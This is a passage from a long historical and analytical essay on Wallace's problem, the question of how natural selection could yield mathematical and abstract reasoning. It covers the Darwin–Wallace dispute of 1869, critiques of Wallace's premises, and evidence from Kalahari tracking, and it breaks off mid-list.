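# Wallace's Problem: How Natural Selection Could Produce Mathematical and Abstract Reasoning

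## Wallace, Darwin and the dispute of 1869

Wallace's problem is the question of how natural selection could have produced human abilities that seem to have been useless to the people who first had them. Mathematics is the usual example. All humans lived by hunting and gathering until about 12,000 years ago, and a child whose people still live that way can go to school and learn calculus. None of the child's ancestors used calculus, and nobody did before the seventeenth century. Yet the child learns it with a brain inherited from those ancestors, and on the standard account natural selection builds up only what helps an organism survive and leave offspring.

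The problem is named after Alfred Russel Wallace (1823–1913), an English naturalist and collector who arrived at the theory of natural selection independently of Charles Darwin. The Linnean Society of London heard papers by both men in 1858. In 1869 Wallace announced that selection could not have produced the human mind and that some higher intelligence must have guided its development. Darwin was dismayed. Few biologists have accepted Wallace's conclusion, but the difficulty he raised is real, and those who reject a guiding intelligence have proposed other explanations. Some hold that foragers needed far more reasoning than Wallace thought, and others that mathematical ability is a by-product of abilities that were useful for other reasons. Still others point to mate choice, or to competition between people that continually increased the reasoning they needed.

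### Natural selection and some terms

Animals produce far more young than can survive, and the young differ from one another but tend to resemble their parents. In *The Origin of Human Races and the Antiquity of Man* (1864), Wallace illustrated the consequence with an imaginary predator that is well adapted to its country until a run of cold winters makes food scarce. Some of its offspring have slightly thicker fur or run slightly faster. These survive while the slower and thinly furred ones die, and because the survivors' young resemble them, the species becomes faster and furrier over thousands of generations. Nobody plans this result, and selection doesn't prepare a species for future conditions. Fur thickens because it helps in the present winter, never because a colder age is coming. Wallace's later argument about the mind depends heavily on this point.

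Biologists measure success in natural selection by fitness, the number of surviving offspring a type of organism leaves compared with other types. A type of rabbit that raises six young to adulthood is fitter than one that raises four, even if the second type runs faster. An adaptation is a feature that spread because its effects raised fitness. Thick fur, for example, raises fitness by keeping an animal warm.

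Many features were not selected for their current use. Blood is red because the iron-bearing molecule that carries oxygen is red, and the colour itself does nothing for the animal. Such a feature is a by-product, meaning that it arose alongside an adaptation without being selected itself. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, two American evolutionary biologists, called by-products "spandrels", after the spaces an architect unavoidably creates by setting arches side by side. An exaptation is a feature that now serves a use for which it was not originally selected. Feathers are the textbook example, since dinosaurs that could not fly had them, probably for warmth or display, long before birds used them to fly.

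Surplus capacity is a mind's ability to learn to do more than its ancestors' lives required. The nearest bodily equivalent is the hand, which can learn to play the piano even though pianos are about three centuries old. Wallace used both the hand and the piano in his case against natural selection.

### Wallace's position in 1864

In the early 1860s Wallace still applied natural selection to human beings, including their minds. The historian Joel Schwartz (1984) dates the first public statement of his views to 1 March 1864, when he read his paper on human races to the newly formed Anthropological Society of London. The paper begins by contrasting humans with other animals. A grazing animal that has been sick for a day or two falls behind the herd, and a predator takes it. Among humans, Wallace pointed out, the group feeds its sick, and the less active fish or gather fruit while the swift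 hunt, so a bodily weakness no longer means death. Humans also adapt to new conditions by making sharper spears or warmer coats, where another species would need stronger claws or a layer of fat.

Wallace concluded that the human body had almost stopped evolving and that selection now acted on the mind instead. He argued that tribes whose members had more foresight, sympathy, self-restraint and ability to act together would outlast those with less, so every slight improvement in these qualities would accumulate, just as thicker fur had in the imaginary predator.

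The paper also ranks living peoples from low to high and presents the dying out of colonised peoples as an inevitable effect of the same law. This is ugly to read now, but it shows how much Wallace was then willing to attribute to selection. He credited it with the "wonderful intellect" of the Germanic races, whom he ranked highest, as well as with the plainer virtues of cooperation. Darwin thought highly of the paper. In a letter of 28 May 1864, which Schwartz quotes, he offered Wallace his own notes on the human species because he did not expect ever to use them.

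### The letters and the article of 1869

Darwin did use them in the end. In the spring of 1869, while working on the book that became *The Descent of Man* (1871), he learned that Wallace had changed his position. Near the end of a letter dated 24 March, Wallace warned him that an article he had written for the *Quarterly Review*, a conservative London journal, ventured for the first time on "some limitations to the power of natural selection". Wallace expected Darwin to find them weak, but insisted that he had not included them to please the journal's readers. He said they expressed a deep conviction, based on evidence that the article left out and that he considered "absolutely unassailable".

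On 27 March 1869 Darwin wrote to Wallace, "I hope you have not murdered too completely your own & my child," meaning the theory of natural selection. Darwin was revising *On the Origin of Species* for its fifth edition, and in the same letter he told Wallace that he had been moderating his zeal and attributing much more to "mere useless variability", or differences that neither help nor harm. He added that it would be curious if the two of them had reached similar conclusions.

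Darwin and Wallace had reached nearly opposite conclusions. Darwin was conceding that some features have no use and need no special explanation, while Wallace was about to argue that a feature as elaborate as the human brain does need a special explanation if it has no use.

The article, published in April, reviewed new editions of two books by Sir Charles Lyell, the leading British geologist of the day and a friend of both men. Most of its 36 pages deal with geology or defend natural selection against its critics, and only the last four discuss humans. There Wallace argued that the brains of the peoples he called "savages" were very little inferior to those of Europeans in size and complexity, while their mental needs were very little greater than those of animals. Selection supplies only what is useful at the time, he reasoned, so it could have given such people no more than "a brain a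 little superior to that of an ape". He also argued that the hand, the organs of speech, the hairless skin and the upright form had all appeared before there was any need for them.

Wallace inferred from this that a guiding power had been at work, and he compared it to a stockbreeder. Humans had used the ordinary laws of variation and inheritance to produce wheat, the seedless banana and the London dray-horse, which nature might never have produced unaided. Someone who knew those laws perfectly but had never heard of breeders might scoff at the idea that any intelligence had been involved, and would be wrong. Wallace suggested that a higher intelligence might have steered human evolution in the same way. The comparison shows that such guidance is conceivable, but the case that it happened rests entirely on his claim that the brain's development beyond a certain point had been useless.

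Darwin recorded his first reactions to the article in a private note. He mostly copied out Wallace's assertions in shortened form, with rows of exclamation marks, and ended by remarking of Wallace that it seemed as if "some new spirit had possessed him". His letter to Wallace of 14 April 1869 is gentler. He called the exposition of natural selection "inimitably good" and scolded Wallace for leaving out his own share in the discovery. But he said he would have thought someone else had added the closing pages if Wallace had not told him otherwise. "I differ grievously from you, & I am very sorry for it," he wrote. He saw no need for an additional cause in the case of humans.

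That is a flat disagreement, and no argument comes with it. Darwin said the subject was too long for a letter.

The evidence that Wallace had kept out of the article came from spiritualism, the belief that the dead communicate with the living through mediums. In his reply of 18 April 1869, he told Darwin that his opinions on humans had changed "solely" because of a series of remarkable physical and mental phenomena, which he had been able to test and which he believed demonstrated forces that science did not yet recognise. He named three respected investigators who agreed with him, among them the electrician Cromwell Varley, and asked Darwin to suspend judgement until they all showed "some corroborative symptoms of insanity". He admitted that a few years earlier he would have found such opinions about humans equally wild himself.

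### Lyell, the piano and the burden of proof

Lyell took a middle position. In a letter to Darwin of 5 May 1869, he welcomed the idea that a supreme will might guide the laws of nature, because he doubted that selection could explain all of evolution. But he thought Wallace's points about the hand and the voice were easy to answer. A parrot with Shakespeare's mental powers, he said, could have dictated *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, and Michelangelo might have carved his statues with the hand of one of the higher apes. If Lyell was right, Wallace's case rests mainly on the mind, and the hand and larynx add little to it.

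The same letter contains Wallace's answer to Lyell, which is in some ways clearer than the article. Wallace would not confine the guiding power to the brain. He thought it highly improbable that so many features favouring mental development occurred together in humans, and in no other animal, by coincidence. He also listed the faculties he had in mind, including "calculations of numbers", "abstract reasoning", and ideas of symmetry, justice and the infinite.

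Wallace's example was a girl he had seen years before in London with a boy, both of them Bushmen, foragers of southern Africa. She "played very nicely on the piano". Unless Darwin could show how a latent musical faculty had helped those who had it to win in the struggle for life, Wallace would go on believing that some other power had developed it. He held that the burden of proof lay with those who thought selection sufficient. One remembered performance is weak evidence about a whole people. Still, like the child who learns calculus, the girl had picked up a skill that her ancestors' way of life gave them no occasion to use.

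The demand that Darwin find a use for each faculty is more open to question. It assumes that each faculty must have been selected for its own usefulness, but Wallace had himself described exceptions among bodily features. In his 1864 paper he repeated Darwin's examples of parts that change together, such as the deafness of blue-eyed cats and the imperfect teeth of hairless dogs. No one thinks the imperfect teeth were useful to the dogs. If a musical or mathematical faculty were similarly connected with useful abilities, its lack of a separate use would prove very little.

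Neither man changed his position. On 22 January 1870 Wallace wrote to Darwin that he was about to publish his essays on natural selection as a book, and that the last of them would set out his "heterodox opinions as to Man". That essay, *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*, expanded the few pages of 1869 into a full argument that the forager's brain has "a surplusage of power". Four days later Darwin replied, "But I groan over Man". He complained that Wallace was writing like a naturalist who had metamorphosed backwards, even though Wallace's 1864 paper was the best ever to appear in the *Anthropological Review*. He signed himself "Your miserable friend". The Darwin Correspondence Project, which edits Darwin's letters, notes that the two remained cordial and respectful as their disagreements deepened.

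### How far spiritualism explains the change

Historians disagree about whether Wallace changed his mind. His own word "solely" is strong testimony that spiritualism changed it, and the dates fit, since he took up spiritualism in 1865 and 1866, between the paper and the article. Schwartz and another historian, Malcolm Kottler, also believe that he changed his mind. His 1858 essay does not mention humans, which they take to mean that he made no exception for them at the time. Smith (1999) argues in *Alfred Russel Wallace on Evolution* that he did not change his mind. In Smith's view, Wallace had always thought of evolution as moving towards some end and probably left humans out of the 1858 essay on purpose, and spiritualism supplied the missing piece of a view he already held.

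Smith's best evidence is Wallace's 1856 article on the orang-utan, where he argued that many animals have organs of no material use to them and that naturalists were too quick to imagine a use for everything. Wallace's 1864 paper is harder to square with Smith's reading, because it attributes so much of the mind's improvement to selection. Smith would presumably answer that selection could improve a mind without having originated it, since he finds nothing in the early writings to suggest that Wallace ever thought selection had originated human consciousness. The argument in the *Quarterly* is about brains and what foragers need, both of which can be examined with ordinary evidence, and it does not mention spirits.

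### The modern name

The phrase "Wallace's problem" was current by 2014, when the linguist Derek Bickerton published *More than Nature Needs*. Bickerton asks how humans acquired mental capacities far more powerful than survival required, without any mysterious force, and finds the answer in the evolution of language. In a review of the book, Nicchiarelli (2014) used the phrase for the gap that Bickerton was trying to fill. Levinson (2014) reviewed the book in *Science*, together with Michael Tomasello's *A Natural History of Human Thinking*, under the title *Language and Wallace's problem*.

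Linguists often use "Wallace's problem" in a narrower sense. Berwick and Chomsky (2016), in *Why Only Us*, apply it to language alone, and they prefer it to "Darwin's problem" because they say Wallace was the first to see the difficulty. Bickerton's broader question is closer to the one Wallace put to Lyell in 1869, which also covered calculation and abstract reasoning.

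## Wallace's argument, premise by premise

The 1870 essay closes a book that otherwise defends natural selection, and Wallace expected it to surprise his readers. It ranges from the bare human back to the conscience, and in the last pages he argues that matter is a product of mind. The case about the brain fills only nine of its forty pages. It runs in five steps:

1. Natural selection gives a species only what is useful at the time, and only in proportion to the use.
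2. The size of a brain measures its mental power.
3. Living foragers have brains nearly as large as those of Europeans, and so did prehistoric people.
4. A forager's life demands little more than the mind of an ape.
5. Selection therefore did not make the forager's brain, and something else did.

Wallace used the word "savages" for farmers such as the Maori as well as for foragers. His argument depends only on the foragers, because everyone's ancestors foraged.

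Wallace started from Darwin's principle that selection cannot make an animal perfect, but can raise it above its fellows only by as much as it needs to survive among them. He concluded that selection could never produce a feature that was harmful or useless to its first possessors, or one whose use was "not proportionate to its degree of development". He put the brain in the last group because he thought foragers had a far better one than they needed for what they did with it.

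### Skulls and examination marks

Most of the human figures came from the skull collections of J. B. Davis and Samuel Morton. Wallace gave these figures in cubic inches of internal capacity.

| Group | Capacity (cubic inches) |
|---|---|
| Germanic peoples | 94 |
| Inuit | 91 |
| Africans | 85 |
| Aboriginal Australians and Tasmanians | 82 |
| Bushmen | 77 |
| Neanderthal (one skull, estimated) | at least 75 |
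| Gorilla | 30 |
| Orang-utan | 28 |

He summarized all this as a ratio of 10 for the apes, 26 for "savages" and 32 for "civilized man". By volume, foragers' brains are much closer to those of "civilized" people than to those of apes. Wallace added that individual skull sizes overlap between groups. The largest Germanic skull in Davis's collection held 112.4 cubic inches, and an Araucanian skull from South America held 115.5. A Stone Age skull from a Swiss lake dwelling matched that of a modern Swiss youth.

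Wallace used the table to argue that all living peoples have much the same brain, and he was right about that. The table is worthless for ranking peoples, because skull size varies with body size and climate and, as Wallace noted, some of the averages rested on few specimens.

To infer equal mental powers from equal brain volumes, Wallace also had to show that volume measures intellect. He wrote that the skull figures "might almost make us doubt" this, but two observations reassured him. He believed that European men with less than 65 cubic inches of brain were invariably "idiotic", and that great men such as Napoleon and the anatomist Georges Cuvier had heads far larger than average. The first observation concerns brains that had failed to develop normally, and the second is a handful of anecdotes. Neither is evidence that volume measures intellect within the ordinary range, where brain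 size predicts performance on mental tests only weakly.

To show how much a human brain can do, Wallace next turned to Francis Galton's *Hereditary Genius* (1869). Galton, a cousin of Darwin's who studied the inheritance of ability, had obtained marks from the Cambridge honours examination in mathematics. The top forty or so candidates earned the title of wrangler, which Galton considered creditable even for the lowest of them, and the best was the senior wrangler. One year the senior wrangler scored 9,422 and the last man on the honours list 309, about thirty times less. In another year the figures were 7,634 and 237 out of a possible 17,000. Examiners assured Galton that the marks, if anything, understated the ability of the best men.

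Wallace extrapolated downwards from this. Since the man at the bottom of the list was still a fair mathematician, he reasoned that the gap between a good mathematician and people who "only count to three or five" must be enormous, and that a ratio of a thousand to one would probably understate it. Yet their brains differed in mass by a ratio of no more than five to six. He concluded that the forager must have a brain that could, with cultivation, do work far beyond anything he uses it for.

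The thirtyfold ratio between the marks is weak evidence of how much the candidates' abilities differed, because it depends on how hard the exam was. A mark of 237 out of 17,000 mainly shows that the exam was too hard for that candidate. If the examiners had added 1,000 marks' worth of simple arithmetic that every candidate could answer, the scores of 7,634 and 237 would have become 8,634 and 1,237, and the ratio would have fallen from thirty-two to seven with no change in anyone's ability.

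The marks are also hard to reconcile with the premise about brain size. Nobody supposes that the senior wrangler's brain was thirty times as large as that of the last man on the list, or even twice as large, so something other than volume separated them. Wallace could reasonably answer that volume sets what a brain can do "if cultivated and developed", and that cultivation accounts for the rest. But then the thousandfold gap between the mathematician and the forager would mostly reflect schooling.

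### What Wallace thought foragers needed

Wallace argued that a forager could manage with little more than an ape's mind by comparing foragers' behavior with that of animals. He reported that a jaguar drops saliva into the water and seizes the fish that come to eat it. Wolves hunt in packs, foxes bury surplus food, antelopes post sentinels, and orang-utans build places to sleep. He held that Aboriginal Australians, Andaman Islanders and the people of Tierra del Fuego showed no more ingenuity than this, even in using the weapons their free hands allowed them to make. He also claimed that their languages had no words for abstract ideas and that they had no foresight beyond their simplest necessities, and he concluded that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for them.

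This premise is racial prejudice, and it is false. In the essay, Wallace never describes how anyone tracks a wounded animal, remembers where water lies in a dry year or settles a quarrel over meat. He mistook a lack of European arts and sciences for a lack of thought. Darwin and the anatomist Thomas Henry Huxley attacked him on this point, replying that a hunter's life demands a great deal of knowledge and reasoning.

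Wallace's own examples sometimes weaken his argument. In his 1889 chapter *Darwinism Applied to Man*, he repeated Galton's story of a Damara herder in southern Africa who sold two sheep at two sticks of tobacco each. The man was "hopelessly puzzled" when handed four sticks at once, so he took two sticks for one sheep, then two more for the other. Wallace told this as a failure of arithmetic, but it is also a correct procedure, and a sensible one for a man dealing with a stranger.

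### Number, form and infinity

In a separate argument in the 1870 essay, Wallace considered whether particular faculties, by which he meant distinct powers of the mind, could each have been of any use when they first appeared. This argument does not depend on skulls.

Wallace first set aside justice and benevolence. They look like handicaps in a struggle for life, but he still held, as he had in 1864, that selection can favour them because they strengthen the tribe. No such explanation seemed possible for the ideas of eternity and infinity, for intense pleasure in colour and composition, or for the "abstract notions of form and number" behind geometry and arithmetic. These have nothing to do with how people treat one another, and he could see no material benefit in them for early humans. He thought strongly developed faculties of this kind might even have done harm by interfering with the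 sharp senses that a hunter's life depends on. Yet traces of them appear among people who had no apparent use for them, as in the drawings of reindeer and mammoths that Palaeolithic hunters left in France.

Wallace made the same argument about conscience. Usefulness might explain why a tribe values honesty, but he did not see how it could make honesty sacred. His example was a group of prisoners from the Santal people of India, whose captors had released them on parole to work for wages. When cholera forced them to leave, two hundred of them walked thirty miles back to prison with their earnings.

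The argument from faculties is better than the argument from skulls because it addresses how a specific ability could have begun. Its weak point is the assumption, already present in Wallace's 1869 challenge to Darwin, that each faculty needed a use of its own. Wallace considered the alternative once, when he asked whether humans might have lost their hair because hairlessness was tied to some other change. He rejected the idea because hair occurs throughout the mammals without any such tie, and he never considered whether mathematical ability might have arisen through a similar link.

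### From a useless organ to a superior intelligence

In the last step, Wallace went from rejecting natural selection as the cause to proposing another. He reasoned that if a feature was useless or harmful when it appeared but became essential much later, some mind must have foreseen the later use and prepared for it. On this view, the large brain was ready before civilisation needed it, bare skin drove people to invent clothing and houses, and erect posture freed the hands for the arts. He defended this as ordinary scientific method, inferring an unknown cause from facts that "ought not to happen" if only the known causes were at work.

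Wallace also used his comparison with breeders, first made in 1869, to argue that if some higher being had steered human evolution, this would no more refute natural selection than poodles or pouter pigeons do. Critics took him to mean God, and one summed up his view as "man is God's domestic animal". In his *Notes Added to the Second Edition* (1871), Wallace replied that he had meant intelligent beings somewhere between humans and the deity, working through natural laws. He blamed the misunderstanding on a modern inability to imagine such beings, and insisted that the theory was intelligible and "not, in its nature, incapable of proof".

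The breeding analogy is weaker than it looks. A seedless banana is evidence of a gardener because it cannot spread without one, but people with large brains have multiplied across the whole earth without visible help. Without the analogy, Wallace is left with an argument by elimination, that selection could not have made the brain and so a mind must have. That argument works only if the other plausible explanations have been ruled out, and Wallace considered very few. He partly conceded this when he wrote that even if his own theory were wrong, the difficulties would remain and might point to some law more fundamental than selection.

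### The argument of 1889

Nineteen years later Wallace made the case again without the evidence from skulls. In the last chapter of his book *Darwinism* he accepted, "at all events provisionally", that selection had produced the human body and with it the larger brain. He now denied only that selection had produced certain mental faculties, chiefly the mathematical, musical and artistic, and he offered two arguments.

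One of Wallace's premises is that no people had ever survived because of mathematics. He held that serious mathematics had been possible only since the introduction of decimal notation and had flourished for about three centuries. In his examples, the Greeks beat the Persians through military training and patriotism, and the Romans, whose roads and camps perhaps show some mathematical skill, fell to barbarians who had almost none. So either early humans lacked the mathematical faculty, and it grew from almost nothing to Isaac Newton's in a very short time, or they had it and never used it. Wallace thought the second possibility was harder to explain and argued from the first.

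He would have done better with the second. A few centuries is far too short a time for selection, or any other gradual change in heredity, to turn people who could barely count into mathematicians. Wallace seems to have come to a similar view. According to Stack (2024), he told a newspaper in 1913 that human intellect and morals were largely unchanged since ancient Egypt.

In a footnote to the chapter, Wallace responded to the point that some Aboriginal Australians could keep an accurate count to 100 or more when they had to. He argued that because their languages had no words for such numbers, they could never have needed them, so the ability must have come from something other than use. On this reasoning, either finding would support his argument, since foragers who could not count had no need of arithmetic and those who could had a faculty beyond their needs. His only evidence about what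 they needed was the missing words.

The other argument, which first appeared in 1889, is statistical. Selection weeds out individuals who fall short in anything that matters, so a trait it has shaped should be present in everyone and vary little. Wallace put the usual variation at about a fifth or a sixth of the average. If the average is 100, most individuals fall between 80 and 120. He believed that running speed, strength, eyesight and skill in following a trail all kept within these limits among "savages". But he wrote that probably fewer than one person in a hundred has mathematical ability, and that a first-class mathematician exceeds ordinary people by a hundredfold, or perhaps a thousandfold. The one-in-a-hundred figure came from two mathematics masters at a large English public school. A music master gave him a similar figure for real musical talent. Wallace concluded that selection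 could not have produced traits so rare and so uneven.

Wallace's comparison uses two different scales. He measured bodies as one might measure running speed in metres per second, where the gap between a good runner and an average one is modest. He measured mathematicians in something more like races won, where the gap is immense because a runner who is ten per cent faster wins nearly every time. His schoolmasters were also estimating how many boys had a special taste or capacity for mathematics. In the same note, he admits that many more "can be drilled into a fair knowledge of elementary mathematics". That wider ability is the one that needs explaining, and most people share it and it does not vary especially widely.

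The 1889 argument is also in tension with the 1870 one. In 1870 Wallace was puzzled that everyone has a power few people use, and he called the higher faculties "always latent" in foragers. But if ninety-nine people in a hundred lack the mathematical faculty altogether, there are only a few unusual individuals to explain, rather than a general surplus.

Even if the statistics were sound, they would show only that selection had not worked directly on mathematical talent. The talent could still be a by-product of other traits that selection had favored. The German biologist August Weismann had already proposed that talents are to some extent a "bye-product" of a highly developed mind. Wallace quoted him in a footnote and dismissed the idea in a sentence.

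### What survives

Wallace's problem is shorter and harder to dismiss without the premises about brain size and the apelike forager. Children of every people can learn mathematics if someone teaches them. Some of these peoples descend from populations that separated tens of thousands of years ago, before anyone farmed or wrote, and they are very unlikely to have each acquired the ability independently afterwards. Foragers must therefore have had it, yet no forager solved an equation or proved a theorem. Natural selection can favour an ability only for what it does at the time, but it seems to have left foragers able to do something that none of them did. This version of the problem allows that foragers were as clever as anybody else.

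Recent writers state the problem in much the same way. The psychologist Steven Pinker reduces it to Wallace's claim that abstract intelligence was of no use to ancestral humans, and in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010) he calls the result an "apparent paradox" that evolutionary theory can dissolve. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* (2022) adds a comparison with our nearest relatives. Over the past two million years, human ancestors lived mainly on the savannah while chimpanzees and bonobos lived in rainforest, and the paper's objection is that the mental difference looks far too large to be explained by that difference in habitat.

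So far the argument shows only that doing mathematics was not why the ability spread. Wallace's conclusion that selection could not have produced the ability also requires the premise that selection never produces more than a species needs, and the whole argument now rests on that premise.

Wallace states this premise more strongly as the essay goes on. At the start, selection lifts an animal only a little above "his fellow beings". About ten pages later, it leads to a degree of organisation "exactly proportionate to the wants of each species, never beyond those wants". The later version treats need as fixed by the way a species lives, like the warmth of a coat in a given climate. In the earlier version, need depends on how good the competitors are. If the competitors are other people who are also improving, the amount of intelligence a person needs has no obvious limit.

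The claim also confuses why a feature spreads with what it can do. No feature spreads because it will be useful later, but a feature can still do things beyond the work for which selection favoured it. Psychologists have trained pigeons to tell paintings by Monet from paintings by Picasso, an ability that never benefited any pigeon's ancestors. Wallace knew of similar cases in humans. He saw that the hand has powers that foragers do not use, but he counted this as a further sign of a guiding intelligence. If every exception in humans counts as the intelligence's work, no fact about humans can refute the claim. Pigeons are a fairer test because nobody, including Wallace, thought that a higher being had prepared them to tell painters apart.

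Some modern authors keep the rule and look for a need that Wallace missed. According to Nicchiarelli, Bickerton holds that a gain in intelligence is extremely improbable unless the way a species makes its living demands it. He finds that demand in scavenging about two million years ago, when human ancestors had to recruit helpers to butcher large carcasses and drive off rival scavengers, and so had to communicate about things out of sight. But his account of grammar departs from the rule. He holds that words arose to meet this need, and that grammar came later, as the brain reorganised itself to handle words quickly and efficiently, which made human thinking far more powerful than scavenging required.

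The rule has some force because organs use energy. An organ that uses a lot of energy should shrink if much of it brings no benefit, since individuals whose version used less would leave more young. An adult human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. If the capacity for mathematics took up tissue of its own, foragers who often went hungry would have been spending energy on tissue that did not benefit them.

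## The reply that foragers needed powerful reasoning

Wallace himself provided some of the best evidence against his view. In an essay on instinct in his 1870 book, he argued that people who cross trackless forest find their way by learning, not by some special homing sense. He wrote that a good hunter knows the bearing of every hill, the junctions of the streams and the vegetation of each tract, perhaps for a hundred miles around, and steers by the mossy side of trees and the flight of birds at morning and evening. Travellers describe their routes around the fire at night, and Wallace thought the survival of whole tribes depended on how complete this knowledge was.

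Huxley (1871), in *Mr. Darwin's Critics*, quoted the passage alongside Wallace's question, from the same book, about what in such a life raises people "many grades above the elephant or the ape". Huxley had met foragers on a naval voyage to Australia in the 1840s, and he found the description admirable but incomplete. He added knowledge of the properties of plants and the habits of animals, the making of nets and balanced spears, and languages that a trained European struggles to master. He also held that a hunter following game reasons by induction and deduction, accurately enough to earn some reputation in science if he applied the same reasoning to other matters. He concluded that the "intellectual labour" of a good hunter "considerably exceeds that of an ordinary Englishman", and noted that even Civil Service examiners never expected a candidate to know a parish as well as a hunter knows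 his territory.

Wallace's two passages contradict each other. If whole tribes depend on knowledge like this, they needed more than a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's. But most of Huxley's list concerns how much a hunter must know and notice, and a person can know a great deal without being good at abstract reasoning. Huxley's remark about tracking comes closer to showing that foragers needed such reasoning, but he did not develop it.

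### Porpoises, wolves and yams

Huxley added that if foragers had more brain than they needed, so did animals whose evolution nobody attributed to a guiding power. Porpoises have large, deeply folded brains, but he doubted that they were much troubled with intellect or that their brains were preparation for "some accomplished cetacean of the future". He thought a wolf's brain had the same size and form as a dog's, yet dogs learn feats that wolves don't. By Wallace's reasoning, he argued, a higher power must have bred wolves from some inferior stock so that they could one day become dogs.

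Huxley's porpoise is no longer a good example. Porpoises hunt by sonar, and many of their dolphin relatives live in complex societies. In 1871 Huxley failed to see what the porpoise needed its brain for, much as Wallace had failed with the forager. The wolf is a better example. Dogs have smaller brains than wolves of the same size, so breeders cannot have made the sheepdog by enlarging its brain. Much of what lets it follow a shepherd's whistle was probably already present in its wild ancestors.

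Huxley proposed direct uses for the faculties of number and form. "He who counts a little better than others, gets most yams" when people barter, he wrote, and also makes the shrewdest estimate of an enemy's numbers. A good storyteller or a skilled paddle carver benefits in the same way.

This part of Huxley's reply doesn't work as it stands. He had shown that Wallace underrated the hunter's mind, but he underrated it too when he claimed that the "lowest savages" have no more idea of number and form than animals do. He thought these abilities appear only in fairly advanced societies, which then select for them. If that were true, peoples whose ancestors never lived in such a society would lack the abilities, but their children learn mathematics as other children do. Yams are also usually a crop, and the capacity for mathematics is older than farming.

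### Darwin's answer

In *The Descent of Man and Selection in Relation to Sex*, Darwin replied briefly to Wallace's claim that selection would have produced a brain only a little better than an ape's. He noted that humans, even with the simplest technology, have spread more widely than any other highly organised animal. They make weapons, tools and traps, cross to nearby islands on rafts or canoes, and use fire to make tough roots digestible and poisonous ones harmless. Darwin attributed these inventions to observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason, so he could not understand how Wallace could make the claim. He added in a note that it would surprise anyone who had read Wallace's 1864 paper.

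The list shows that reasoning benefited foragers. It is less clear how much reasoning each person needed, because people copy inventions. One person may have worked out how to wash the poison from a root, and thousands of others only had to remember the method.

A page later Darwin went further, arguing that a creature whose hand and arm were good enough to throw a stone accurately, or to chip a flint into a rough tool, could with practice make almost anything a civilised person makes, at least as far as mechanical skill goes. Selection for throwing and chipping would have been enough to produce a hand that could make a watch, without any selection for watchmaking. If the mind is similar, much depends on how demanding a forager's ordinary reasoning was.

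### Tracking as hypothesis and test

Louis Liebenberg, a South African who gave up a university course in physics and mathematics to learn tracking from Kalahari hunters, has supplied the detail that Huxley left out. In *The Origin of Science* (2013), he distinguishes two ways of following an animal. In systematic tracking, the hunter follows the signs one by one without going beyond the evidence. This works well on open sand, but on hard or broken ground it can be so slow that the hunter never catches up. In speculative tracking, the hunter forms a hypothesis about what the animal was doing and where it was going, predicts where its tracks should appear, and goes there to look. If there are no tracks where the ground would show them, he revises the hypothesis.

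Liebenberg (2013) gives an example in *Tracking Science* of how much a hunter can infer. !Nam!kabe, a !Xõ hunter from Botswana, was following a wildebeest. He saw from trampled ground where it had slept, so he knew the tracks leading away were from that morning. They ran straight, which meant the animal was going somewhere in particular. Further on he found several sets of its prints from different days and concluded that this was its regular feeding ground. It was now about midday, when a wildebeest is likely to rest in the shade. He moved on quietly and found it under a tree close by.

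Hunters also disagree, as researchers do. In one case the wind had erased all the footprints in a pan, a shallow basin where antelope lick salt, and only dried droppings remained. One tracker, Kayate, said they were from a gemsbok and that he could not tell where it had gone. !Nam!kabe said they were from a hartebeest. He inferred from the age of the droppings, the direction of the wind at the time and the animal's feeding habits that it had come from the east and gone west to feed, and would then have visited a different pan. Two other trackers took opposite sides. Liebenberg could not tell who was right, but only !Nam!kabe had given the hunters somewhere to look.

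Some of this reasoning has the same form as steps in a mathematical proof. Near Cape Town, Liebenberg found the tracks of a caracal, a wild cat, that had pounced to the left, then twisted round and leapt back to the right. He first thought it had been chasing a mouse, but a mouse would have left claw marks in the sand, and he found none. The second leap had left deep prints and covered little ground, so the cat must have gone almost straight up. He decided that it had sprung at a bird and then caught it in the air, which he had not known caracals could do. His rejection of the mouse, like a proof by contradiction, has the form "if A, then B; not B; therefore not A".

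The caracal example is weak evidence about foragers because the person reasoning was a former physics student. Hunters' explanations of antelope tracks are better evidence. In 1985 a !Xõ tracker told Liebenberg that steenbok, springbok and gemsbok have pointed hooves because they escape by running fast over open country and need to grip the sand, while duiker, kudu and eland have rounded hooves because they dodge through bushes. In 2012 four other trackers gave essentially the same account. They may all have learned it from a common tradition, but someone had still grouped together animals of very different sizes and explained the shape of their feet by how they flee.

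In 1976 the ethologist Nicholas Blurton Jones and the anthropologist Melvin Konner published a study of what the !Kung (who call themselves Ju/'hoansi), another Kalahari people, knew about animals. According to Liebenberg, they found that the hunters distinguished between what they had seen, what they had reconstructed from tracks, and what they thought might happen. The hunters readily admitted ignorance, kept their own observations apart from what others claimed to have seen, and seemed to expect scepticism from one another.

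Their beliefs could still be wrong. /Gwi trackers of the central Kalahari, who have eleven names for kinds of ants and termites, once saw ants carrying live termites into a hole while other ants brought eggs out. They inferred that the ants turn termites into eggs, which explains what they saw but is false. Liebenberg rightly offers this as an example of people forming hypotheses out of curiosity. Because hunting does not depend on knowing where ants' eggs come from, the example also suggests that a hunter's errors are corrected mainly when they leave him with less meat.

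Lenssen-Erz and Pastoors (2021) similarly discuss tracking as a combination of induction, deduction and abduction (reasoning from evidence to the explanation that would best account for it). Liebenberg makes the stronger claim that tracking requires fundamentally the same intellectual abilities as modern physics. Wolff (2015), an American philosopher, found it plausible that big brains were an advantage in hunting, but called the step from speculative trackers to modern scientists "very debatable".

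The step to mathematics is even more debatable. Liebenberg relies on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued that mathematics is "quasi-empirical" because mathematicians make conjectures, look for counterexamples and revise. Liebenberg reasons that if science and mathematics involve the same processes, then mathematics requires the same abilities as tracking. But Lakatos was describing how mathematicians arrive at theorems, and they also prove them. More recently, in *The CyberTracker Story*, Liebenberg (2026) says one needs to show that tracking, physics and mathematics share the same reasoning.

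### An armadillo hunt

Tracking isn't the only kind of foraging that involves reasoning. Pinker quotes the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö, who live in the Amazon forest and both garden and hunt, catch armadillos. The animals live several feet underground in long burrows with more than one entrance. The hunters proceed as follows:

1. They look for a cloud of insects that gathers only around the mouth of an occupied burrow.
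2. They light crusty material from old termite nests at the entrance, because it burns slowly and gives off thick smoke, and fan the smoke inside.
3. They find the other entrances by watching where smoke rises, and seal them with dirt.
4. They spread out on hands and knees with their ears to the ground, listen for the animal, and dig where they hear it.

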